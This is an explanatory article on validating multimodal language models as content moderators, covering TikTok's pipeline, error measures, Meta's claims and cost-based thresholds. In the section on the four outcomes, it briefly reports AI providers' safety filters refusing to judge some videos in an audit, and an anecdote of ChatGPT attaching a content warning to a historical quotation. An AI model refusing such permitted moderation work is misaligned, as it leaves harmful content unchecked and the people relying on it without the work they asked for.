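# Validating multimodal language models as content moderators before deployment

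## How a multimodal model moderates content, and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means finding content that breaks a service's rules and deciding what to do about it. Social networks, video platforms and marketplaces moderate their users' posts, and companies that run chatbots and image generators moderate what their own systems produce. The rules are set out in a written policy with definitions and exceptions. Content that breaks the policy in force is harmful content for that service, whether a person or an AI system made it. Policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in Meta's.

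A multimodal model is a large language model that takes images, audio or video as well as text. When given a post and the moderation policy, it can judge whether the post breaks the policy. Validating such a model before deployment means measuring how often its judgments are right on the organisation's own content, while mistakes do not yet lead to deleted posts.

### One video's path through a platform

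Suppose a user uploads a forty-second video of a kitchen table with small bags of tablets on it. A voice reads out prices, and the caption is "weekend menu, message me". The platform's policy bans the sale of drugs. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, describes the stages such a video goes through on TikTok.

Hash matching finds copies of known illegal files. Software computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and looks it up in lists of known hashes. For child sexual abuse material, TikTok uses lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation. The UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) explains that this lets a platform remove a match without anyone having to look at it. Cryptographic matching finds only identical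 files, while perceptual matching also finds near-copies, such as cropped or recompressed pictures, but produces some false matches. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the British online safety regulator Ofcom, therefore proposes that human moderators check an appropriate share of what the technology detects.

The tablets video is new, so no list contains it. To catch new material, a platform needs software that judges what a file shows, and regulators have begun to ask for this. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that from February 2027, if Parliament approves, large platforms in Britain will have to look for abuse material that nobody has fingerprinted, but only in publicly shared content.

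TikTok automatically classifies each video before other users can see it. Its detectors check for objects in the picture (such as weapons and hate symbols), sound, written text and resemblance to earlier violations. If they find nothing, the video goes live. If they find a possible violation, the system removes the video immediately only in clear-cut cases, such as nudity. Otherwise, it sends the video to a human moderator, who removes it or lets it through. TikTok may review a published video again if a user reports it or it gets many views.

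Besides removing a video, TikTok can keep it out of the recommendation feed, give the account a strike or ban the account. In cases of imminent danger, it contacts law enforcement. When TikTok removes a video, it notifies the user and gives the reason. If the user appeals, human moderators decide.

A multimodal model can serve at more than one of these stages. TikTok's filing mentions using one to extract factual claims from videos so that misinformation moderators can check them faster. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a larger use, which they built as engineers at TikTok. Running a large model on hundreds of millions of new videos a day would cost too much, so a cheap filter first compares each video with a bank of high-risk examples and drops 97.5% of the traffic. The multimodal model judges the rest. In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, this arrangement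 raised the volume of automatic moderation actions by 41%.

### From video to verdict

Many multimodal models cannot take a video file directly, so the operator has to convert the video into text or still images. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared three ways of giving a model a video. The first sent only the caption and a transcript of the audio. The second uploaded the whole file, which two of their four models accepted. The third sent eight evenly spaced frames with the caption and transcript. For a forty-second clip, that is about one frame every five seconds, so the frames may miss an image that appears for only two seconds. The eight-frame version still agreed best with human labels, and it cost about half as much per video as uploading the file.

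These pieces go into a prompt with the policy and instructions on the answer's format. The policy can be short, like Saffari and Pierri's list of 13 categories of harm with a one-sentence definition each. Majumdar and colleagues included Bluesky's label definitions, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. The model usually returns a verdict and a category, sometimes with a reason in free text. For the tablets video, it might return "harmful", "drugs", and a sentence pointing to the prices in the transcript. The reason helps a reviewer check the verdict, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

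A model can be given verdicts other than yes and no. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) added two codes for cases the model could not settle. "Inconclusive evidence" covers a blurred frame or a missing transcript, and the post goes to a senior reviewer. "Inconclusive definition" means that the policy has no clear answer, which is a matter for the people who write it.

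An operator can also turn a yes-or-no answer into a probability. Before a language model emits a word it assigns a raw score to every word it could emit. Wang and colleagues take the scores for "yes" and "no", call them *a* and *b*, and compute

p(yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, p(yes) is about 0.82. The operator picks a threshold. At 0.7 the system flags this video, but at 0.9 it does not.

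To build an older classifier, engineers collect thousands of examples of a harm, people label them, and training produces a model that recognises that harm or a fixed list of harms. If the policy changes, someone has to gather and label new examples, whereas the operator of a multimodal model can rewrite the prompt. How well that works depends a good deal on the model. Without further training, the small open model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 31% on F1, a measure that reflects both missed harm and false alarms, while an older classifier scored 37%. After training on moderation data, the small model reached 61% with 2% of the human labels that the older classifier had needed. By 2026, Majumdar and colleagues were getting useful results from general models with prompts alone.

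### Harm that lies in the combination

In the tablets video, the caption would suit a restaurant and the picture could come from a pharmacist's lesson on safe disposal. They advertise drugs only when combined. A system that checks text and images with separate detectors, and flags a post if either one finds a violation, can miss this kind of post however good the detectors are.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, sort such cases by how the harm arises:

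- Semantic drift: a word changes its meaning next to the picture, as when "odd clothing" turns out to refer to an ethnic costume.
- Contextualisation: an innocent act becomes offensive in its setting, such as telling jokes at a scene of mourning.
- Metaphor: a symbol stands for something else, for instance a clown for contempt.
- Implication: the viewer infers an intention. "Follow someone" beside a shadowy figure suggests stalking.
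- Knowledge: the harm depends on a fact about a culture, such as chrysanthemums, a mourning flower in some countries, at a wedding.

One dataset contains 2,100 pairs of text and image that are harmless separately but harmful together. For many of the pairs, a language model split a harmful scenario into a safe sentence and a safe picture, and human annotators checked the result. Existing moderation services did much worse on these pairs than on openly harmful ones. Because the pairs are partly artificial, they show that the weakness exists but not how often real users exploit it.

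A caption can also make an image harmless. If the same tablets are captioned "what to hand in at your chemist", a moderator that ignores the caption will produce a false alarm.

### Users' posts and AI outputs

The same kind of model can also check the output of an AI system. A user sends a chatbot a question, perhaps with a photograph, and the chatbot drafts a response. A checking model then labels the question, the response or both. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* is a safety classifier, a model that its developer trained specifically for this task. It takes a prompt and, optionally, one image, a response or both. It labels the user's input and any response "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the violated categories on request. NVIDIA's worked example pairs a photograph with a question about how to steal money from "here", and the model needs the photograph to tell what "here" refers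 to.

The job is much like moderating posts. Text and image can again be harmless apart and harmful together, which is why Cui and colleagues cover prompts and dialogues as well as social posts. The verdict has the same form, and the errors fall into the same four boxes. One tool may do both jobs, since OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) names both social media platforms and generative AI companies among its customers. That model returned a probability for each category of harm, but at launch it could judge images only for violence, self-harm and sexual content. Hate speech was still a text-only category, so the model did not check images for it.

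A company can withhold or rewrite a chatbot's response after a verdict and before anyone reads it, and, unlike with a user's post, there is no author to notify or to hear on appeal. The check also has to be fast, because a user is waiting. Safety classifiers have usually come with their developer's own list of harms, which may not match a platform's policy. Newer ones such as *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can apply a policy that the customer supplies and give reasons when asked. A video that someone makes with an AI tool and then posts can pass through both kinds of check, the tool maker's and the platform's.

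### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

An organisation counts the model's errors by comparing its decisions with human judgments, called reference labels. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, people have labelled 30 as harmful and the model flags 60.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 24 true positives | 36 false positives | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 6 false negatives | 934 true negatives | 940 |
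| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all posts that are harmful | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are harmful | 24 / 60 | 40% |
| Recall | share of harmful posts that the model flags | 24 / 30 | 80% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless posts that the model flags | 36 / 970 | 3.7% |
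| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | share of all posts that the model gets right | (24 + 934) / 1,000 | 95.8% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the least useful here. A model that flags nothing has zero recall and zero F1, but its accuracy is 97% because it gets the 970 harmless posts right. That is higher than the accuracy of the model in the table.

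The false positive rate can also mislead. Most of the posts this model flags are harmless, even though the rate is only 3.7%, because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 32 to 1. Real traffic can have a similar ratio, since Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts to be harmful.

Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. A higher threshold on p(yes) tends to reduce false alarms but miss more harmful posts. On the random Bluesky posts, everything the platform's own moderation system flagged was harmful (precision 1.00), but it missed nearly nine in ten harmful posts (recall 0.12). Google's Gemini 3.5, working from the written policy, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Gemini's F1 was much higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.22. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a platform that removes posts automatically may well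 care more about precision. Ofcom's draft makes providers responsible for the balance. For perceptual hash matching, they should record how they struck it and review it at least every six months.

Some requests produce no verdict because the model provider's own safety filter refuses the material. Saffari and Pierri had this happen with 1.1% of videos and concluded that the refusals hid some of the most explicit harm. A harmful post without a verdict counts as a false negative if the platform would let it through. When a separate filter selects which videos reach the model, the harmful videos it misses also lower the system's recall. If the filter passes on 90% of harmful videos and the model catches 80% of those, the system's recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Wang and colleagues drew their offline test videos from those their filter had passed on, so their scores measure the model alone and leave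 out videos the filter had dropped.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label the same posts will agree on many of them by luck, particularly when nearly everything is harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa measures how much two moderators agree beyond what chance would give, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two moderators label 100 posts. They both call 15 harmful and 75 harmless, and they disagree on the other 10, with each moderator calling five of those harmful. They agree on 90% of the posts. Each called 20 posts harmful, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

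If harm is rarer, the moderators might both call one post harmful and 89 harmless, and again disagree on the remaining 10, with each calling five of them harmful. They still agree on 90% of posts, but chance agreement rises to 0.887 and kappa drops to about 0.11. Kappas from samples with different shares of harmful content are therefore hard to compare.

Researchers use kappa to measure agreement between human labellers and between a model and the reference labels. The two people who labelled the posts in Majumdar and colleagues' study reached 0.813. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight frames, reached 0.42 against the reference labels, compared with 0.38 for the whole video file and 0.17 for text alone. It scored highest on Italian accounts, where about half the test videos were harmful, and lower on French accounts, where about a fifth were. Part of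 that gap arises because kappa depends on how common harmful videos are, so it is weak evidence that the model handles French content worse.

### Benchmark scores and validation

A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of labeled items on which anyone can score a model. The score depends on the items, the policy behind the labels and the share of items that are harmful. NVIDIA reports that its classifier has an accuracy of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.38 on RTVLM, a benchmark of prompts, and an accuracy of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.73 on another, MM-SafetyBench. F1 is lower than accuracy on the first and higher on the second because F1 exceeds accuracy exactly when true positives outnumber true negatives, which tends to happen when most of the test items are harmful.

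In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts and 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, with the same policy in the prompt. The second score is only 0.01 higher than a model would get by flagging every post. About 84% of the moderated posts were harmful by the reference labels, so that model would have a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

Validating a system for a particular use means measuring how the whole system, including its prompt, threshold and filters, performs on the organisation's own traffic under its own policy. Even a realistic benchmark can't establish this for another organisation. Majumdar and colleagues took posts from Bluesky's live feed, but Bluesky doesn't publish the rules it gives its human moderators. The researchers filled in the detail from the rules of an outside automated service, and members of the team labelled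 the posts. Bluesky would have to repeat the exercise with its real rules and its own moderators. NVIDIA likewise tells customers that putting its model into a product requires further testing on data from the intended use.

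## The claim that these models will solve moderation

### Earlier promises

People hoped for an automatic fix to moderation before large language models existed. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach observed in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that companies and legislators looked for technical solutions as governments pressed the big platforms to deal with hate speech and misinformation. The available tools were hash matching and classifiers. When the pandemic began in 2020, many platforms quickly automated more of their moderation. The digital rights group EFF urged them to keep the change temporary, but wrote in 2026 that automation had become the norm.

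*Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a process in which policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then applies the rule to the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels and clarify the rule if its wording was ambiguous. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and then the model, or a smaller one trained on its labels, moderates at scale. OpenAI said this would cut the time for a policy change from months to hours, make decisions more consistent and relieve moderators of mental strain. It also warned that the model could carry biases from its training and that people should keep checking the results.

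OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* accepted that AI had a role but objected to the belief that "AI will solve it". For *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) spent six months entering slurs and historical texts into ChatGPT. It responded to a typed quotation from Malcolm X with only a content warning, but to a screenshot of the same quotation with an explanation. Boicel calls her experiments unscientific, and they mostly tested the chatbot's own rules, whereas OpenAI proposed giving the model a platform's policy.

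OpenAI's multimodal moderation model followed in 2024. In a test of 40 languages, it scored 42% higher than the company's previous moderation model, and the largest gain, 6.4 times, was in Telugu. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and cannot exceed 1. If the new Telugu score was 6.4 times the old one, the old one was below 0.16. OpenAI compared the model only with its predecessor, so the results do not show whether it moderates better than people.

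By May 2025, Meta was describing language models in its quarterly integrity report as "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", the American public radio station WYSU (2025) reported.

### Meta's figures

Meta (2026) went further in March 2026. It announced that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to "more advanced AI systems", once they consistently beat its current methods, and rely less on outside vendors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta published these results from early tests:

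| Task | Meta's result | What Meta does not report |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much violating content found as by review teams, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | How many posts each side judged, how many were harmful, who decided |
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day found that no review team had caught | Total number of attempts, false alarms |
| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated | Genuine accounts wrongly removed |
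| Ads with scams and other serious violations | 7% fewer views | Length of the test, comparison group |
| Languages | Covers languages spoken by 98% of people online; earlier systems covered about 80 languages | Accuracy in any of them |

In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

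Some outlets turned this into a claim about jobs. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) referred to staff in its headline and left out the restriction to some types of content. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* kept the restriction but referred to "content review employees". A review request is one post or ad waiting for a person's decision. If one type of content makes up a fifth of all requests and models take over 90% of those, the number of requests left for people falls by 18%. Working hours may fall by less, because the remaining cases can take longer.

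The claim about languages has grown in a similar way. Within days of the announcement, the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They referred to 98% of the languages that people online speak. Meta's figure, however, was a share of people online, most of whom speak one of a fairly small number of languages.

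### What evidence each claim needs

A company that says its models moderate better than people may mean that the models detect more violations, cost less, decide more consistently, cover more languages, spare human moderators from viewing harmful content, or make decisions that users have reason to accept.

A fair comparison of detection requires the reviewers and the model to judge the same posts, and someone has to establish how many of those posts are harmful. If Meta did this for sexual solicitation, and its model found twice as many harmful posts as the reviewers did, then the reviewers found at most half of them. The result may then reflect weak reviewing as much as a strong model. If instead the model searched all posts while the reviewers saw only those that users had reported, the doubling partly reflects how many posts each examined.

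The "rate of mistakes" is ambiguous too. Suppose reviewers remove 300 harmful posts and 100 harmless ones, and the model removes 600 harmful posts. If the rate means the share of removals that are wrong, a 60% cut takes it from 25% to 10%, and the model removes about 67 harmless posts. If it means the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that are removed, the model removes 40. Neither rate measures how much harm the model missed. The 600 harmful posts it removed could be 60% of the total or 6%, depending on whether there were 1,000 harmful posts or 10,000.

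The reference labels also need a source other than the decisions of the reviewers being compared, who would otherwise score 100% by definition. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Those experts may have supplied the labels here too, but Meta doesn't say so. It also doesn't give separate results for text, images and video.

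The baseline can also change with a platform's policies. After Meta changed its moderation policies in January 2025, wrongful takedowns fell by half within two quarters, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals of some kinds of content also fell by as much as half. A platform that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgment is no better.

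Sexual solicitation was probably one of the models' best areas. Meta told the Financial Times in June that, on average, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The 7% drop in views of bad ads is also modest, but unlike the other figures, it measures how much harmful material users saw.

The Financial Times's sources spoke of savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that money is the main motive. A fair calculation would use the cost per correct decision, including computing, staff who check the model, appeals and the damage from errors. Huang (2024) argued in *Content Moderation by LLM* that in easy cases the models' extra cost and delay offset much of their advantage in accuracy. Cheap filters like the one Wang and colleagues built at TikTok weaken that argument, because they pass only a small part of the traffic to the large model.

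Consistency means the same post gets the same verdict every time. An organisation can measure it by running the same posts repeatedly, along with copies that differ in trivial ways. A model can pass this test and still give the wrong verdict every time. Meta publishes no consistency figure, and it has changed models since its first tests. It reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling employees to switch to its own Muse Spark, so the March results may describe a model that Meta no longer uses.

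Evidence of language coverage would be recall and false positive rate in each language, measured against labels from people who speak it, because a model can accept text in a language and still judge it badly. A large relative gain is not enough evidence. The Telugu score rose more than sixfold but was still poor because it started very low.

Whether automation spares moderators harm depends on how many hours they spend with disturbing material and how they fare afterwards. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work it wants to automate, which should reduce their exposure. Wisniak (2025) doubts this argument in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). She writes that platforms that cared about moderators would hire more of them and pay them better, and that the real aim is to cut costs. She may be right about the motive,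 but a system built to save money can still spare people from watching abuse. Her stronger objection is that poorly paid workers label the data that trains these systems, so some of the exposure moves to them. Their work is also insecure. Meta ended a contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without jobs, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

Legitimacy concerns whether users have reason to accept a decision even when it goes against them. Evidence for it includes how often users get a useful explanation, how quickly appeals correct mistakes, and whether errors affect some groups more than others. Meta promises that users can still appeal and that people will make the final decision when a user appeals the disabling of an account, but its announcement includes no results on any of these measures.

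### The case for optimism

An imperfect model can still be worth using, because current moderation is poor. Even Wisniak describes human review as expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful, and older automated tools as bad at interpreting context. If reviewers really miss half the sexual solicitation they see, a better detector would protect many people.

The Oversight Board has examined Meta's enforcement for six years. Its co-chairs wrote that the plan could prevent wrongful removals, give users better explanations, enforce rules on a scale that human review cannot reach, spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in languages with little training data.

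Several of these benefits could come from a model's ability to apply a written policy. Such a model can also explain its decisions in the user's language, and an operator can change a rule and rerun thousands of test posts the same day, faster than anyone could retrain a workforce of reviewers. Testing can also improve the policy, since disagreements between the model and the experts expose unclear wording. Dave Willner, a Stanford researcher who has worked on such systems, once changed his mind about a moderation decision after reading a model's reasoning, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that he also expects models to let users and small communities set their own standards, but considers performance across languages and cultures an open question.

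Progress since 2023 supports the optimists. Wisniak cites a 2024 system that correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable content but caught only 43.1% of violations. In 2026, Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 67% on random Bluesky posts. Its precision was too low for automatic removal, but the model could have been very useful for finding cases for human review.

Wisniak herself supports such uses. She would have models sort the simpler cases, offer moderators a second opinion and summarise trends, while people make the final decisions. Interviewed by Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, she said the most promising uses were in explanations, notices and appeals, but she thought automatic removal was still too risky.

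In their conditional welcome, the Board's co-chairs warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that safeguards may not keep up with a sudden crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including performance across cultures and in conflict zones. The Board has since had early, confidential access to Meta's system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board invited the public to recommend ways to test and audit such models.

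### When people disagree about the rules

Measuring accuracy assumes that each post has a right answer. Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, argued that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should, though he accepted that AI "seems like the perfect response" to the volume of violations. He had earlier written in the magazine Logic that large platforms differ in kind from small ones and do not serve a single community.

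Huang offers a way to tell when accuracy is the right measure. In easy cases the answer is clear, and users want it to be correct, fast and open to inspection. A case becomes hard for one of four reasons:

- The facts or context are unclear. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur.
- The rule is vague. Meta removed a post with a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels under a ban on "support" and "praise" for dangerous people, but it gave no examples to explain either word.
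- Two rules or values conflict. Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it showed a nude child, then restored it for its historical importance.
- The letter of a rule defeats its purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that this followed the rules but overturned it as contrary to Facebook's own values and human rights law.

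More careful judgment does not make such disagreements go away. By Huang's count, at least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024. He argues that in hard cases a platform earns acceptance by giving good reasons and letting users take part, for example through appeals. He adds that overall accuracy can hide unfairness. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if most of its errors affected LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

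Huang's argument undermines only part of Meta's claim. He grants that the great majority of cases are easy and that accuracy should matter most in them. Login scams and fake celebrity accounts are mostly easy cases, so his argument doesn't challenge Meta's results on them. It does make those results poor evidence about hate speech or political violence, for which Meta's announcement gives no figures.

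The argument does not favour human moderators either, since they have to apply the same vague rules. Huang himself would use models to separate hard cases from easy ones and to help explain decisions. A verdict like Bachar and colleagues' "inconclusive definition" can alert the policy's writers to a gap in it. The problem arises when the model has to answer yes or no on a case the policy does not settle, and the test then treats one person's opinion as the correct answer.

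Some objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the rules. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, objected to using filters to check speech before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. Making the filters more accurate does not solve this problem. The objection applies to checks like TikTok's, which run before other users can see a video, but not to a model that reviews posts already in public view.

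### When many platforms share a model

Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. Platforms such as Discord or Reddit typically license one or take an open model, then adapt it. Wisniak warns that a bias in the base model then spreads to every platform that fails to correct it, a condition she calls "algorithmic monoculture". She gives the example that if Meta trained its open model Llama to treat pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, other platforms that use Llama would remove them too. A user who wanted to complain might not know whether the platform or the model's developer was responsible.

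Errors matter more when platforms share them. Suppose three platforms each wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts about a protest. If their errors are independent, all three will remove about 1 in 8,000 of these posts. If they use the same model with the same prompt, all three may remove 1 in 20. The real difference is smaller because human moderators and older classifiers also share biases. But even Meta, which develops its own models, reportedly relied on Google's for a time.

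Including the policy in the prompt offers some protection. Willner recommends doing this for every decision, so that the model's task is to apply the written rules. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested six open models on more than 50,000 posts from hundreds of servers on Mastodon, a network in which each server sets its own rules. Experts surveyed for the paper thought the models' verdicts were close to their own judgments. The paper also found that the models could adapt to different communities, so platforms with different policies can use the same model.

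A prompt can settle only what the policy spells out. If the policy bans "praise" of terrorists without defining the word, the model relies on what it learned in training, and every platform that uses the model with a similarly vague rule may get the same slant. Wisniak's account of how this spreads is plausible, but her Llama example is hypothetical, and the evidence she cites on Palestinian content concerns Meta's own earlier moderation. An organisation can check for this by giving the same posts and policy to models from different developers. A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes if their errors differ, which is one reason to follow Wisniak's advice and use more than one. Changing supplier will not fix an error that all the models make.

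## Deciding what the model may do and how well it must do it

A model good enough to flag videos for a reviewer may be far too unreliable to delete them. An organisation therefore has to write down which decision it wants the model to make before testing it.

### The statement of the decision

Ofcom has drafted a form that makes a good starting point. British law lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism and child sexual abuse content. *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annexes 8-9* (2026) shows what a developer might have to declare to get accreditation: which offences the technology detects, which types of data it can process, which languages it covers (and whether it relies on machine translation), and whether people review all, some or none of what it detects. A platform can answer the same questions and add the version of its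 policy and the exact action that follows a verdict.

For the tablets video, the statement might read:

The model checks new public videos of up to three minutes, with speech or captions in English or Spanish, against the drug sales section of the November policy. If the probability of a violation exceeds the threshold, it removes the video and notifies the uploader. Human moderators decide appeals. Videos without a verdict go to the review queue. Livestreams and private messages are out of scope.

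Each phrase determines part of the test. "Spanish" means the test set needs Spanish videos, and "removes" limits how many wrongful flags the organisation can accept. Adding Portuguese later, or letting the model ban the sellers, would be a new decision that needs its own test.

### What an error costs under each action

| Action | Result of a wrongful flag | Result of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a review queue | A reviewer loses a minute or two | Review comes late, or never if reviewers don't reach the end of the queue |
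| Advise a reviewer | Little, unless the reviewer follows the bad advice | Little, unless the reviewer follows the bad advice |
| Remove a post | The author loses the post until an appeal succeeds | Users see the post until someone reports it |
| Disable an account | A person loses posts, contacts and perhaps income | The offender keeps posting |
| Block an AI output | The user gets a refusal and may rephrase | The output reaches the user at once, and perhaps nobody else ever sees it |

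Ranking is the most forgiving of these uses. It needs the harmful posts to come near the top and doesn't depend on any threshold.

Disabling accounts leaves the least room for error, partly because errors on single posts add up. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless posts, and a user publishes 100 harmless posts. If the errors are independent, that user has a 78% chance of at least one wrongful flag and a 19% chance of three or more, so a three-strike rule would wrongly ban about one in five such users. A false positive rate that seems acceptable for removing posts can therefore be far too high for disabling accounts.

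### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful flag and C_miss the cost of a miss. A flag is a mistake only if the post is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. Leaving the post alone is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_wrong < *p* × C_miss,

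which rearranges to

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

This is a standard result in machine learning, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains the reasoning with a table of costs adapted from Elkan. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a deleted post. The people responsible for the policy only need to say how many harmless posts they would remove to take down one more harmful one. If they say four, a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag and the threshold is 1/5.

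A third option is to send the post to a person, at a cost of C_review. If the reviewer always decides correctly, review is the cheapest choice when *p* lies between C_review / C_miss and 1 − C_review / C_wrong. Here are both rules for two categories, with invented costs:

| | Drug sales | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful removal | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of a miss | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold for removal, without human review | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 |
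| Range sent to a person, if a review costs 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.95 |

If human review is available, a person sees a post that has a 0.6 probability of being a drug sale or an insult. Without review, the suspected drug sale comes down and the suspected insult stays up.

The answer depends heavily on which costs the organisation counts. Bachar and colleagues priced a review at the moderator's hourly rate and an error at the revenue lost when customers leave because of it. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. By the arithmetic above, review is worthwhile only when the model's verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Lost revenue leaves out the harm to whoever buys the tablets. An organisation that includes that harm will get a lower ratio and send more posts to human moderators.

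### When the confidence scores are wrong

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the posts the model scores at 0.8 are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested calibration on about 1,400 English texts from seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 13 percentage points for OLMo 2 to 37 for Llama 3.1. These were small open models judging text, so the gap may differ for a large multimodal model.

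The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores for "yes" and "no" by a constant *T* before turning them into a probability. An engineer chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled posts. Hu's best values of *T* ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and the correction cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

If an operator skips this step, the model's overconfidence causes wrongful removals for insults and misses for drug sales. A raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.75 with *T* = 2.7 and 0.58 with *T* = 9.0. Both are below the 0.80 threshold for insults, so the uncorrected model removes a post that it should leave up. A raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.25 or 0.42 with the same values of *T*. Both are above the 0.20 threshold for drug sales, so the uncorrected model leaves up a post that it should remove.

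Scaling can change verdicts when the threshold is based on how bad each kind of error is. Hu stresses that scaling changes no verdicts, which is true when the verdict is the likelier answer, because scaling never moves a score across 0.5.

Calibrating on a test set that is half harmful leaves a second error, because the scores are then right only for traffic that is half harmful. If 2.7% of live posts are harmful, as on Bluesky, harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 36 to 1. A corrected score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 on the balanced set, but 3 to 36 in live traffic, which is a probability of about 8%. The engineer should adjust the scores for the live rate of harmful posts or, better, calibrate on a random sample of live posts.

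Models trained for moderation need the same check. The four safety classifiers in Hu's test were better calibrated on average than the general models. But *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers it compared, gave many wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

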